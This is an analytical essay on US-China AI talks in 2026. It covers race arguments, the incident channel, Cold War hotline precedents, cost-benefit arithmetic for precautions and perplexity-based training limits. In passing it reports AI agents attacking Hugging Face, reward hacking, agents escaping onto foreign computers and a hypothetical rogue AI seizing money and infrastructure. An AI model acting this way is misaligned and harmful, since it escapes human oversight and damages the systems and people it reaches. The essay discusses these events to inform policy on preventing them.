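Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, rejected a pause on 8 September. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to the Center for American Progress. After meeting Xi later that month, President Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. But on 17 September, as pressure for regulation grew and AI companies asked the government to slow everyone down, Bessent said the companies can "stop any time", according to the headline of WOAI's *Treasury Sec. Scott Bessent Says AI Companies Can "Stop Any Time"* (2026).

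Bessent's first remark reflects a serious argument that slowing down could hand the lead to someone less careful. Suppose a leading developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it hurries and 5% if it slows down, while its rival has a 30% chance. If the leader hurries, the rival has a 10% chance of finishing first, and the overall risk is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30%, or 12%. If slowing down raises the rival's chance of finishing first to 20%, the overall risk falls to 10%, but if it raises that chance to 40%, the overall risk rises to 15%. With these numbers, slowing down lowers the overall risk as long as the rival's chance of finishing first stays below 28%.

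A pause can therefore reduce the danger if it is short relative to the developer's lead, but increase it if it is too long. If Amodei's country led by six months instead of two years, spending the same share of its lead on safety would mean a six-week delay. The calculation also depends on the rival actually being less careful, which each competitor tends to believe of the others. The Center for American Progress suggests that Beijing probably worries more about an American company rushing out an uncontrollable model than about its own companies doing so.

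Bessent's claim about China is a prediction with little evidence behind it. Xi has said that AI must always remain under human control, but that is not a promise to stop training models. We also do not know that China would refuse a pause that the United States accepted too, even if it would not follow a unilateral American one. If Chinese companies improve their models partly by copying the answers of American models, as the US government alleges, a pause in American releases would also slow them somewhat.

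Washington has also held back its own companies when it thought the danger was great enough. The Center for American Progress says the Trump administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and that OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese models that anyone can download faced no such restriction. Delaying a product is a smaller sacrifice than halting research, but these cases show that some one-sided restraint is politically possible.

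The argument about the careless rival is much weaker against a joint slowdown. According to an article quoted by Downes (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it wanted. If both sides slow down equally and each can check that the other has done so, neither hands over the lead.

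### The race as a lobbying story

Another objection is that people who profit from the race with China partly invented it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* makes this case, drawing on a forthcoming paper by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a proposed California law on safety testing would let China take the lead.

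Chinese policy also fits poorly with the idea of a state race to superintelligence. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national plan for AI, mentions neither artificial general intelligence nor superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state project on that scale would need.

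This is strong evidence against the picture of two governments sprinting for the same finish line. It is weaker evidence against a race between companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build general AI, although with far less money than their American competitors, and American companies would still be racing one another if China had no AI industry at all. A lobbyist's motive doesn't make a claim false either. (Transformer discloses that its own main funder has close links with Anthropic, a company that the article criticises.)

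Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because it could become self-fulfilling. The models support that worry. In them, competitors act on how decisive they believe the race is, so persuading both governments that the winner takes everything could make them hurry. A Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained of a milder effect, saying that the American AI plan's opening declaration of a race for global dominance had made it harder for people in China to argue for safeguards.

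### Why armies hurry

In peacetime, armies should have more patience than companies. A company may lose customers every day its launch is delayed, but an army that fields a targeting program a year late loses nothing unless there is a war. The pressure on armies to hurry rises sharply in a crisis, when there is least time for testing.

Armies also want weapons that obey, because a drone that ignores an order to return or attacks its own side does its commander more harm than good. This is a good reason to expect defence ministries to be more cautious than companies selling chatbots, and it helps explain why no government is known to have let AI launch nuclear weapons. But officers have accepted unready systems before, including NORAD's computers and the Soviet early-warning satellites.

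Ensuring that AI systems follow orders also does little to prevent inadvertent escalation. A program can follow its orders and still fire faster than anyone can check, or correctly find a radar site whose destruction makes the other side fear for its nuclear forces. The security dilemma pushes both sides towards such systems, even if each tests its own thoroughly, because each fears being slower than the other.

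Most military software gives only a gradual advantage, which usually makes a race less dangerous in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. For example, a program that sorts satellite pictures 10% faster doesn't decide a war. The exception is a flash war between autonomous weapons, where a lead of a few seconds might decide a battle.

Commercial haste can add to military haste. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI, which both won large defence contracts in those years, had pressed for more spending, citing China. Armed forces also buy models that companies developed for the civilian market, so even an army that is in no hurry may depend on a model whose developer cut testing short to stay ahead of a competitor.

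## What the United States and China have agreed, and how earlier agreements worked

The American and Chinese governments have reached a few understandings on AI since 2024, despite their rivalry. Most are only a sentence or two long, and the newest rests on an American official's statement in a television interview. Washington has also used similar measures for six decades, first with Moscow and then with Beijing, with mixed results.

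### Geneva and Lima

Officials from the two countries held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint text. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said its delegation had raised China's misuse of AI, while Beijing said that its own delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the meeting produced no significant results, but adds that both sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. (Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser at the time.)

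On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan calls this a joint statement, though it appeared as matching sentences in each government's own account of the meeting. The leaders also favoured developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", but neither government defined that phrase.

That one sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. According to Sullivan, Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing to it would set China somewhat apart from Russia.

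RSIS points out that the pledge is a political declaration, not a binding treaty. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a president who picked the first response on a list ranked by software would not be breaking it. RSIS also found that neither country's 2025 national AI plan dealt with AI in nuclear command, so the plans did not extend the pledge to warning, analysis or planning.

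### From Beijing to the White House

In May 2026 Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. In late September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and China's commerce ministry then announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

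Trump and Xi described their aims for AI very differently when Xi came to Washington. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Hours later, Xi stood next to Trump and said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

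By 26 September both governments had published what they had agreed. The American wording below is from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording is from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
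| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Apart from the American name for AI, the two versions are nearly identical, which suggests that negotiators settled the text together. Both describe a channel that the governments planned to create. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

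Bessent explained the dialogue's purpose more fully in a speech on 10 November, which ChinaTechNews reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and wanted to prevent misunderstanding "between our two systems". Sharing test methods would be directly relevant to loss of control, which the Lima pledge did not cover. But Bessent was describing an American expectation, and the September texts do not mention testing.

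Xinhua's list of results also includes a promise that received less attention: the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If a ship's software mistook a Chinese drill for an attack, this memorandum would probably matter more than the AI channel, which finance and trade officials negotiated. Neither government has explained how the memorandum and the AI channel would work together. An AI agent that broke into a military network would fall under both, and officials could spend hours deciding who should call whom.

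None of these understandings binds AI companies. If a developer finds that its agents have escaped onto foreign computers, the understandings do not require it to tell either government. The channel therefore depends on domestic law or companies' goodwill for its most important information.

### Shenzhen, and what may follow in Miami

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urged both countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control", while Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Xinhua mentions no session of the new dialogue and no progress on the channel.

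The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had reached an important agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
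- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These promises are very different. The first would apply even to the guns that have shot down incoming missiles automatically since about 1980, so Bessent can hardly have meant it literally. A commander could satisfy the third by approving the start of a campaign in which autonomous weapons chose every target. What is being promised also depends on which actions count as "major".

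Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention any agreement on military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026).

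Bessent's report is plausible because it goes only a little further than Xi's public statements. But American officials seem to have only Bessent's recollection to cite after Shenzhen, whereas after Lima they could cite Beijing's own published words. His recollection would be a poor basis for a complaint if China later fields a weapon that seems to break the promise.

Presidents Trump and Xi may soon have a chance to write it down. The leaders of the G20 group of large economies are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) lists "super intelligence" among the themes. In July, the South China Morning Post's sources described the summit as a backdrop for a Trump-Xi meeting (Patrick, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, 2026). That meeting had not yet taken place in early December, and Reuters expected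 it to settle unfinished business on tariffs and the trade truce.

### The hotline and the duty to notify

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line. The "red telephone", as it became known, was a teleprinter link, because people can mishear or mistranslate speech. Operators at each end sent test messages around the clock.

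American and Soviet leaders first made serious use of the line during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and American carriers launched aircraft to help it. Soviet ships were watching the carriers, and the Soviets might have concluded that the United States was joining the war. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria.

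Nobody can know whether Moscow would have misread the aircraft without Johnson's message. But the message was useful because Johnson knew what his own forces were doing, and Soviet crews could watch the aircraft to check whether he was telling the truth. In an AI incident, the government making the call may have neither advantage. OpenAI, for example, did not know for days that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

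In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union went further and signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation, and to report unidentified objects on its warning systems, or signs of interference with them, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement is the closest Cold War model for an AI incident channel, but its record is discouraging. During the false alarm of November 1979 the Americans apparently told Moscow nothing. Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter afterwards that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The Soviet government did not report its own false alarm in 1983 either, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s.

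Both governments had an excuse for staying silent, because each could decide for itself whether an event had created a risk of war. They also had a strong motive, since admitting a false alarm would reveal to an enemy that the warning system was unreliable. A government would have a similar motive to hide a breach at one of its AI companies, especially if explaining the breach meant revealing what the company's best model could do.

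Countries have been much better at giving notice of planned actions. The 1971 agreement required advance notice of missile tests that would fly beyond a country's borders towards the other country. A 1988 agreement extended this to all launches of long-range missiles, and in 2023 Russia said it would keep sending those notices even as it suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States. China gave Washington some advance notice in September 2024 before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific. A country gives up little by sending such a notice, because the other side would see the launch anyway. But the notice must also reach the people watching the radar, which did not happen with the Norwegian rocket of 1995.

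### Rules for ships

The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 dealt with a different problem, the harassment between American and Soviet warships during the 1960s. In May 1967, the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement banned acts such as pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in a mock attack, or shining searchlights at their bridges. It also gave crews signals for announcing what they were about to do, and the two navies met every year to go through complaints.

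Most historians consider the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union a success. In 1985 the US Navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the decline, but the annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 ruined them. Three conditions probably helped: the rules covered specific acts that a captain could see, both navies stood to lose ships and sailors if collisions continued, and admirals handled complaints in private, which spared both countries public embarrassment.

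The agreement could not prevent deliberate acts. In February 1988, two Soviet warships intentionally bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. The agreement was easier to accept because it did not limit what either navy could build or where it could sail.

AI fits this model only in part. Officers could agree on rules for how an uncrewed boat or aircraft behaves near the other side's ships, because a ship's crew can see whether it keeps its distance. The crew could not see whether a person had approved its target. A rule for autonomous weapons would therefore work best if it covered their movements. Naval practice gives the least support to promises about human involvement, like the one Bessent described.

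### Calls that Beijing did not answer

The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998 and another between their defence ministries since 2008. In 2014 they agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air. These arrangements have often failed during crises.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane landed on the island, where China held its crew of 24 for eleven days. American officials said their first calls went unanswered for hours. This may have been partly because leaders in Beijing were waiting for reports from their own armed forces, which blamed the American crew. The crisis ended when the American ambassador delivered a letter that twice used the words "very sorry". Faster contact would have helped in the first hours, but the two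 governments spent most of the eleven days arguing over blame.

In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing refused. Its defence ministry later said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for talks. China had already cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, had complained in 2021 that the hotlines had "rung in an empty room for hours upon hours".

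These failures were more political than technical. Moscow and Washington treated their hotline as something to keep open however angry they were, whereas Beijing treats military contact as a favour it can withdraw. Chinese officers may also lack the authority to speak before the Party leadership has settled on a position. Many Chinese strategists also distrust the purpose of hotlines. They object to American patrols near China's coast, and some have compared safety rules for those patrols to giving a seat belt to a driver who insists on speeding.

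The lines have worked in some circumstances. Intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack, so in October 2020 and January 2021 General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart and assured him that none was coming. No one had died, neither side wanted an apology, and Milley was offering information that Beijing wanted.

Military contact also seems to go with calmer behaviour. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of its aircraft by Chinese pilots in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. Biden and Xi then agreed to restore military talks, and such intercepts became rarer. It is unclear whether the talks caused the decline, because Xi may have ordered both changes as part of the same improvement in relations.

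If China treats the AI channel like the military lines, it may stop answering after the next dispute over Taiwan. Engineers who exchange technical warnings every month would be more likely to stay in touch than ministers who speak only in emergencies, for much the same reason that the American and Soviet navies kept meeting after 1979.

### What Beijing wants from the talks

Xi used nearly the same words about human control in September and November. Roytburg points out that speakers at the UN Security Council had used similar language a day before Xi did so at the White House, and that such language lets Beijing present itself as the responsible party. The phrase commits China to very little, because it doesn't specify which systems must remain under human control or who must ensure that they do. But Xi said it to an American president both times, so American negotiators can reasonably ask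 what China is doing to put it into practice.

Chinese commentators are more suspicious than Xi's tone suggests. Asia Times (2026) reports that, before the September summit, state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead, and predicted that it would tighten its controls anyway. US actions partly support their view. Shortly before the May summit, the White House accused actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Fudan CGAIG, an AI governance centre in Shanghai. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in data centres abroad.

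Some governments fear that safety will become an acceptable reason for holding China back. Pakistan's foreign minister raised this concern at the Security Council in September, warning that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracy. China had made the same argument in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which opposed "creating barriers and disrupting the global AI supply chain".

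China therefore wants the talks to separate real security threats from technological competition. An escaped agent or a false alarm would count as a security threat, while a Chinese company's purchase of fast chips would count as competition. The distinction is reasonable, but China also gains from it, since looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. It is also hard to apply, because the same chips can train a medical model or one that attacks power grids. Bessent rejected the distinction in the same interview where he announced the military understanding, arguing that America's technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

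This disagreement is likely to affect Bessent's proposed exchange of test methods more than warnings about escaped agents. A warning needs to reveal little beyond the addresses and code involved. A Chinese developer that showed American officials how well its model could break into computers would reduce a shared danger, but it might also give them evidence for another export control.

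## Whether joint precautions are worth their cost

Joint precautions have costs, such as engineers' salaries, secrets that a rival learns, or products that reach the market a year late. A precaution is worth its cost if

r × L > C + a × L

where r is the probability of catastrophe that it removes, a is any probability that it adds, L is the loss from a catastrophe, and C is the cost of the precaution.

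Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. A well-staffed incident channel might cost $100 million a year. If it adds no risk, it pays for itself by lowering the yearly chance of catastrophe by one in a million. A slowdown of AI development that costs $500 billion a year in delayed products and research would have to lower that chance by half a percentage point to break even, or 5,000 times as much. These figures are illustrative, but the gap is wide enough that someone could reject the slowdown as too expensive and still favour the channel.

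Even people who doubt both dangers should probably want the channel. The superforecasters' estimates in the 2022 tournament implied about a 0.07% chance each year of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity. The channel would be worth its cost if it prevented one in 700 of those wars.

The slowdown would have to remove much more risk to justify its cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid, which averages about 0.14% a year. Removing all of that risk would not justify a slowdown that costs $500 billion a year. If the chance is instead 10% within a decade, or about 1% a year, the slowdown would have to remove half of the risk to be worth that cost.

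The slowdown is easier to justify if the loss is larger or if the slowdown has lasting benefits. Valuing 800 million deaths at $1 million each raises the loss to $800 trillion, and the slowdown then breaks even if it lowers the yearly risk by only about 0.06 percentage points. A short slowdown might also give researchers time to make every later system safer. Even with the loss at the original $100 trillion, a two-year slowdown costing $1 trillion would break even if it lowered the risk for the whole century by one percentage point, for example from 10% to 9%.

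However, any risk the precautions add could matter more than the money they cost. In the earlier example of a careless rival, a slowdown that gave up too much of the lead raised the overall risk from 12% to 15%. At $100 trillion per catastrophe, that increase is an expected loss of $3 trillion, six times the slowdown's annual cost. A channel can also add risk if officials believe a false message or wait for an explanation while an attack continues, but it seems likely to help far more often.

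### Whether a large enough loss justifies anything

This arithmetic seems to justify almost any precaution if the loss is large enough. Someone who counts all future generations might put the cost of extinction at a billion times $100 trillion. The slowdown would then be worth its cost if it lowered the yearly risk by one in 200 billion, a reduction too small for anyone to rule out.

But the loss, L, multiplies both the risk a precaution removes and the risk it adds. When L is that large, the precaution's cost, C, hardly matters, and the precaution is worthwhile only if it removes more risk than it adds. No evidence could show whether a slowdown lowers the risk by one in 200 billion or raises it by as much by helping a careless rival. An enormous loss therefore doesn't justify every precaution, and it makes being wrong about whether a precaution raises or lowers the risk more serious.

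A reasonable rule is to credit a precaution with changing the probability of disaster only if someone can describe how it would do so and point to some evidence. A crisis channel between the United States and China meets this standard, because President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow in 1967 to explain aircraft movements that Soviet leaders might have misread. Governments also pay to prevent unlikely disasters in other fields. After the flood of 1953, the Netherlands set out to protect its most populous coast with sea defences that could withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years.

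### From pledges to limits

The measures under discussion run roughly from cheap to costly:

| Measure | Danger it mainly addresses | How it would help | Whether the other side can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge of human control | Escalation | Keeps a person in the decision to use force | Hardly, because outsiders can't see who approved an attack |
| Incident channel | Both | Explains an accident before anyone retaliates | Partly, because a government can hide an incident |
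| Notice of tests and exercises | Escalation | Prevents crews from misreading a planned act | Mostly for exercises, hardly for tests inside a data centre |
| Shared safety research and evaluations | Loss of control | Helps every developer find and repair dangerous behaviour | Only for what the other side chooses to share |
| Joint red lines | Both | Tells each side which acts the other won't tolerate | Only if the act is visible and its author is known |
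| Limits on capability | Loss of control | Gives safeguards time to catch up | Only with access to the other side's models or chips |

Pledges are easy to make partly because governments promise what they already want to do. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Biden and Xi negotiated only the timing and context of their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, since each had his own reasons to keep humans in control of them. If they are right, the pledge has probably changed little so far. It might become useful later if a general proposes an automatic nuclear response and a minister can cite the president's promise to oppose it.

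An incident channel does more because it gives the other side information it lacks. Lawfare describes a case in which an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell China's military that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In another case, China learns that an AI system in a third country is amassing money on stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure, and the two governments may have only minutes to act together. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends ways to address weaknesses in the existing hotlines' speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Engineers on call, an agreed form for reports and a backup line would fix much of this for little money.

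The two armed forces could also announce exercises with drone swarms, giving the area, the dates and the number of craft, much as countries announce missile launches. Notices would help less with tests of AI models. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through public services that kept changing, so a list of OpenAI's own network addresses would not have identified the agents.

Sharing safety research is one of the least burdensome precautions against loss of control, and a country could benefit from publishing its own even if the other published nothing. The Center for American Progress notes that Chinese developers might build American safety techniques into the models they release for anyone to download. It also argues that better techniques for alignment and control give no country a long-term competitive advantage, which is probably too optimistic. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien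 Mind* that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been closely tied to progress in AI as a whole. One of his examples is training on human feedback, which was essential to the first AI assistants. Some safety research would therefore help a rival build better products, and governments should count that as a drawback of sharing.

Evaluations reveal more than research papers do. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, compares them to crash tests for cars and wants the two countries to discuss how to organise red teams. These groups try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix it. Singer would not let either side explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge, in fields such as biology, that developers feed into models. These restrictions keep the risk of sharing low, but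 they also limit the benefit, since a government can know how a rival tests its models without knowing how dangerous those models are. Some ignorance may even help, because rivals who learn that they are closely matched can have more reason to take risks.

Joint red lines would require substantial negotiation. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, suggests that they cover AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. A rule against AI attacks on nuclear command networks would be clear enough, but the victim would still have to find out who was responsible. A government that had publicly promised to respond might also feel obliged to retaliate for an accident.

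### How much to ask of the talks

The Center for American Progress proposed an ambitious agenda for the September talks. It called for an "AI red phone", a definition of which "genuine security threat" would require slowing down, and a working group on pacing. It also called for a joint declaration in favour of publishing research on alignment and control, and a statement from both presidents. American officials would begin by briefing the Chinese on the Hugging Face attack and answering their questions. The two governments have since agreed on a channel and a dialogue, but the texts they published in September don't mention pacing.

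The case for joint precautions relies on self-interest and does not require trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. This gives Beijing a good reason to want warnings about American systems, but a weaker reason to accept limits on Chinese developers, who probably worry the Party less.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose much less, with technical experts from both governments meeting regularly to exchange methods for assessing and reducing risks, without negotiating anything. They call this "parallel," a term borrowed from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, meaning that neither side would make its own testing or restraint conditional on the other's. Red lines might follow after years of contact had restored some trust. They want both countries to send engineers as well as senior officials. In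 Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese brought diplomats, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

Singer also favours narrow talks, and rejects any deal in which Washington relaxes its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. But Singer is more hopeful than in 2024, because China now invests more in AI safety. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Jack Clark of Anthropic said the results resembled his company's. Daniel Castro adds in ITIF's *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) that joint research, incident reporting and red-team tests don't require the two countries to share any laws.

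Some former officials want governments to go further. Chris McGuire, who served in the Biden administration, favours agreements that would probably place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Jake Sullivan has also urged both countries to take AI risk seriously, though his experience with the nuclear pledge suggests progress will be slow.

Parallel action suits the less burdensome precautions, because each country benefits from its own and can start at once. It cannot produce a joint slowdown, in which each country holds back only because the other does.

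Opponents of talks doubt that Beijing would take part honestly. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* summarises their argument that China has a long history of dissembling over military contacts and arms control and will use the talks to complain about export controls. The contributor accepts that they may be right, but replies that China now pays more attention to AI risk and that the 2024 statement shows limited agreement is possible. This reply is convincing for small steps, but it gives little reason to expect agreement on steps that require concessions, because the 2024 statement required none from either country.

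Talks might also lead governments to neglect precautions at home. An official who is already holding talks with China may feel less need to make companies monitor their agents. Nobody can measure this effect, but governments can reduce it by judging the talks on practical results, such as whether someone answers a test call at night. Leaks are a smaller problem for a channel used to report incidents than for exchanges of AI test results.

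The complaint that agreements bind only the honest side is most serious for limits on capability. Suppose that, compared with having no agreement, a country gains 10 points if both sides respect a limit but loses 30 if it complies while the other cheats. Complying is then worthwhile only if the other side is more than 75% likely to comply. If inspectors could catch cheating early enough to reduce the loss to 5 points, that threshold would fall to about 33%. Verification therefore makes a deal possible between governments that hardly trust each other, but only if inspectors have something to measure.

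### Measuring capability with perplexity

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that AI companies could use for shared limits. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model reads the text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity, also known as loss, is the average of

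−ln(probability given to the correct token)

so a lower score is better. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score about 0.69.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki asks developers to commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

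Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

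Negotiators would have little time to settle these questions. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss scores of OpenAI's models, where lower is better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would take eleven months at the earlier rate and about seven weeks at the recent one.

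Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. The one that divides it into 125 tokens scores 0.80, and the one that divides it into 160 scores 0.63. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and dividing by the number of characters would remove most of the difference. The choice of text is a harder problem. OpenAI used some of its own private code, which other companies can't use, while a published text might end up in a model's training data.

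Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own scores and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it to set a limit. He argues that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results.

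OpenAI's models support the first of these criticisms. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that loss also differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress between those two models. Reward hacking also comes from reinforcement learning, so a limit that shifted effort to that stage could make behaviour like the July attacks more common.

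A company could easily game a limit on pre-training perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that does not use the letter Z. Suppose one token in 500 contains that letter, and the model assigns each of those tokens a one-in-a-billion probability. Its log-perplexity rises by about 0.04, enough to offset three months of progress at the recent rate, while its useful abilities hardly change. They still think perplexity limits would do some good, and prefer them to requiring companies to argue in writing that a model is safe, because a number is harder to manipulate than an argument. But they think other ways of slowing AI development are better.

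Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers caps on computing power. Limits on finished models would let companies keep discovering better training methods, which they or a thief could use as soon as the limits ended. Countries could also check each other's compliance with a cap on computing power more easily, because inspectors can count chips. But a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers perplexity as a measure to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using chips more efficiently. If efficiency doubled every year, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of four times as much computing after two years.

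Stein-Perlman also doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. If nobody can show that developers have reached the milestone, a limit meant to last six months could continue for years and cost more.

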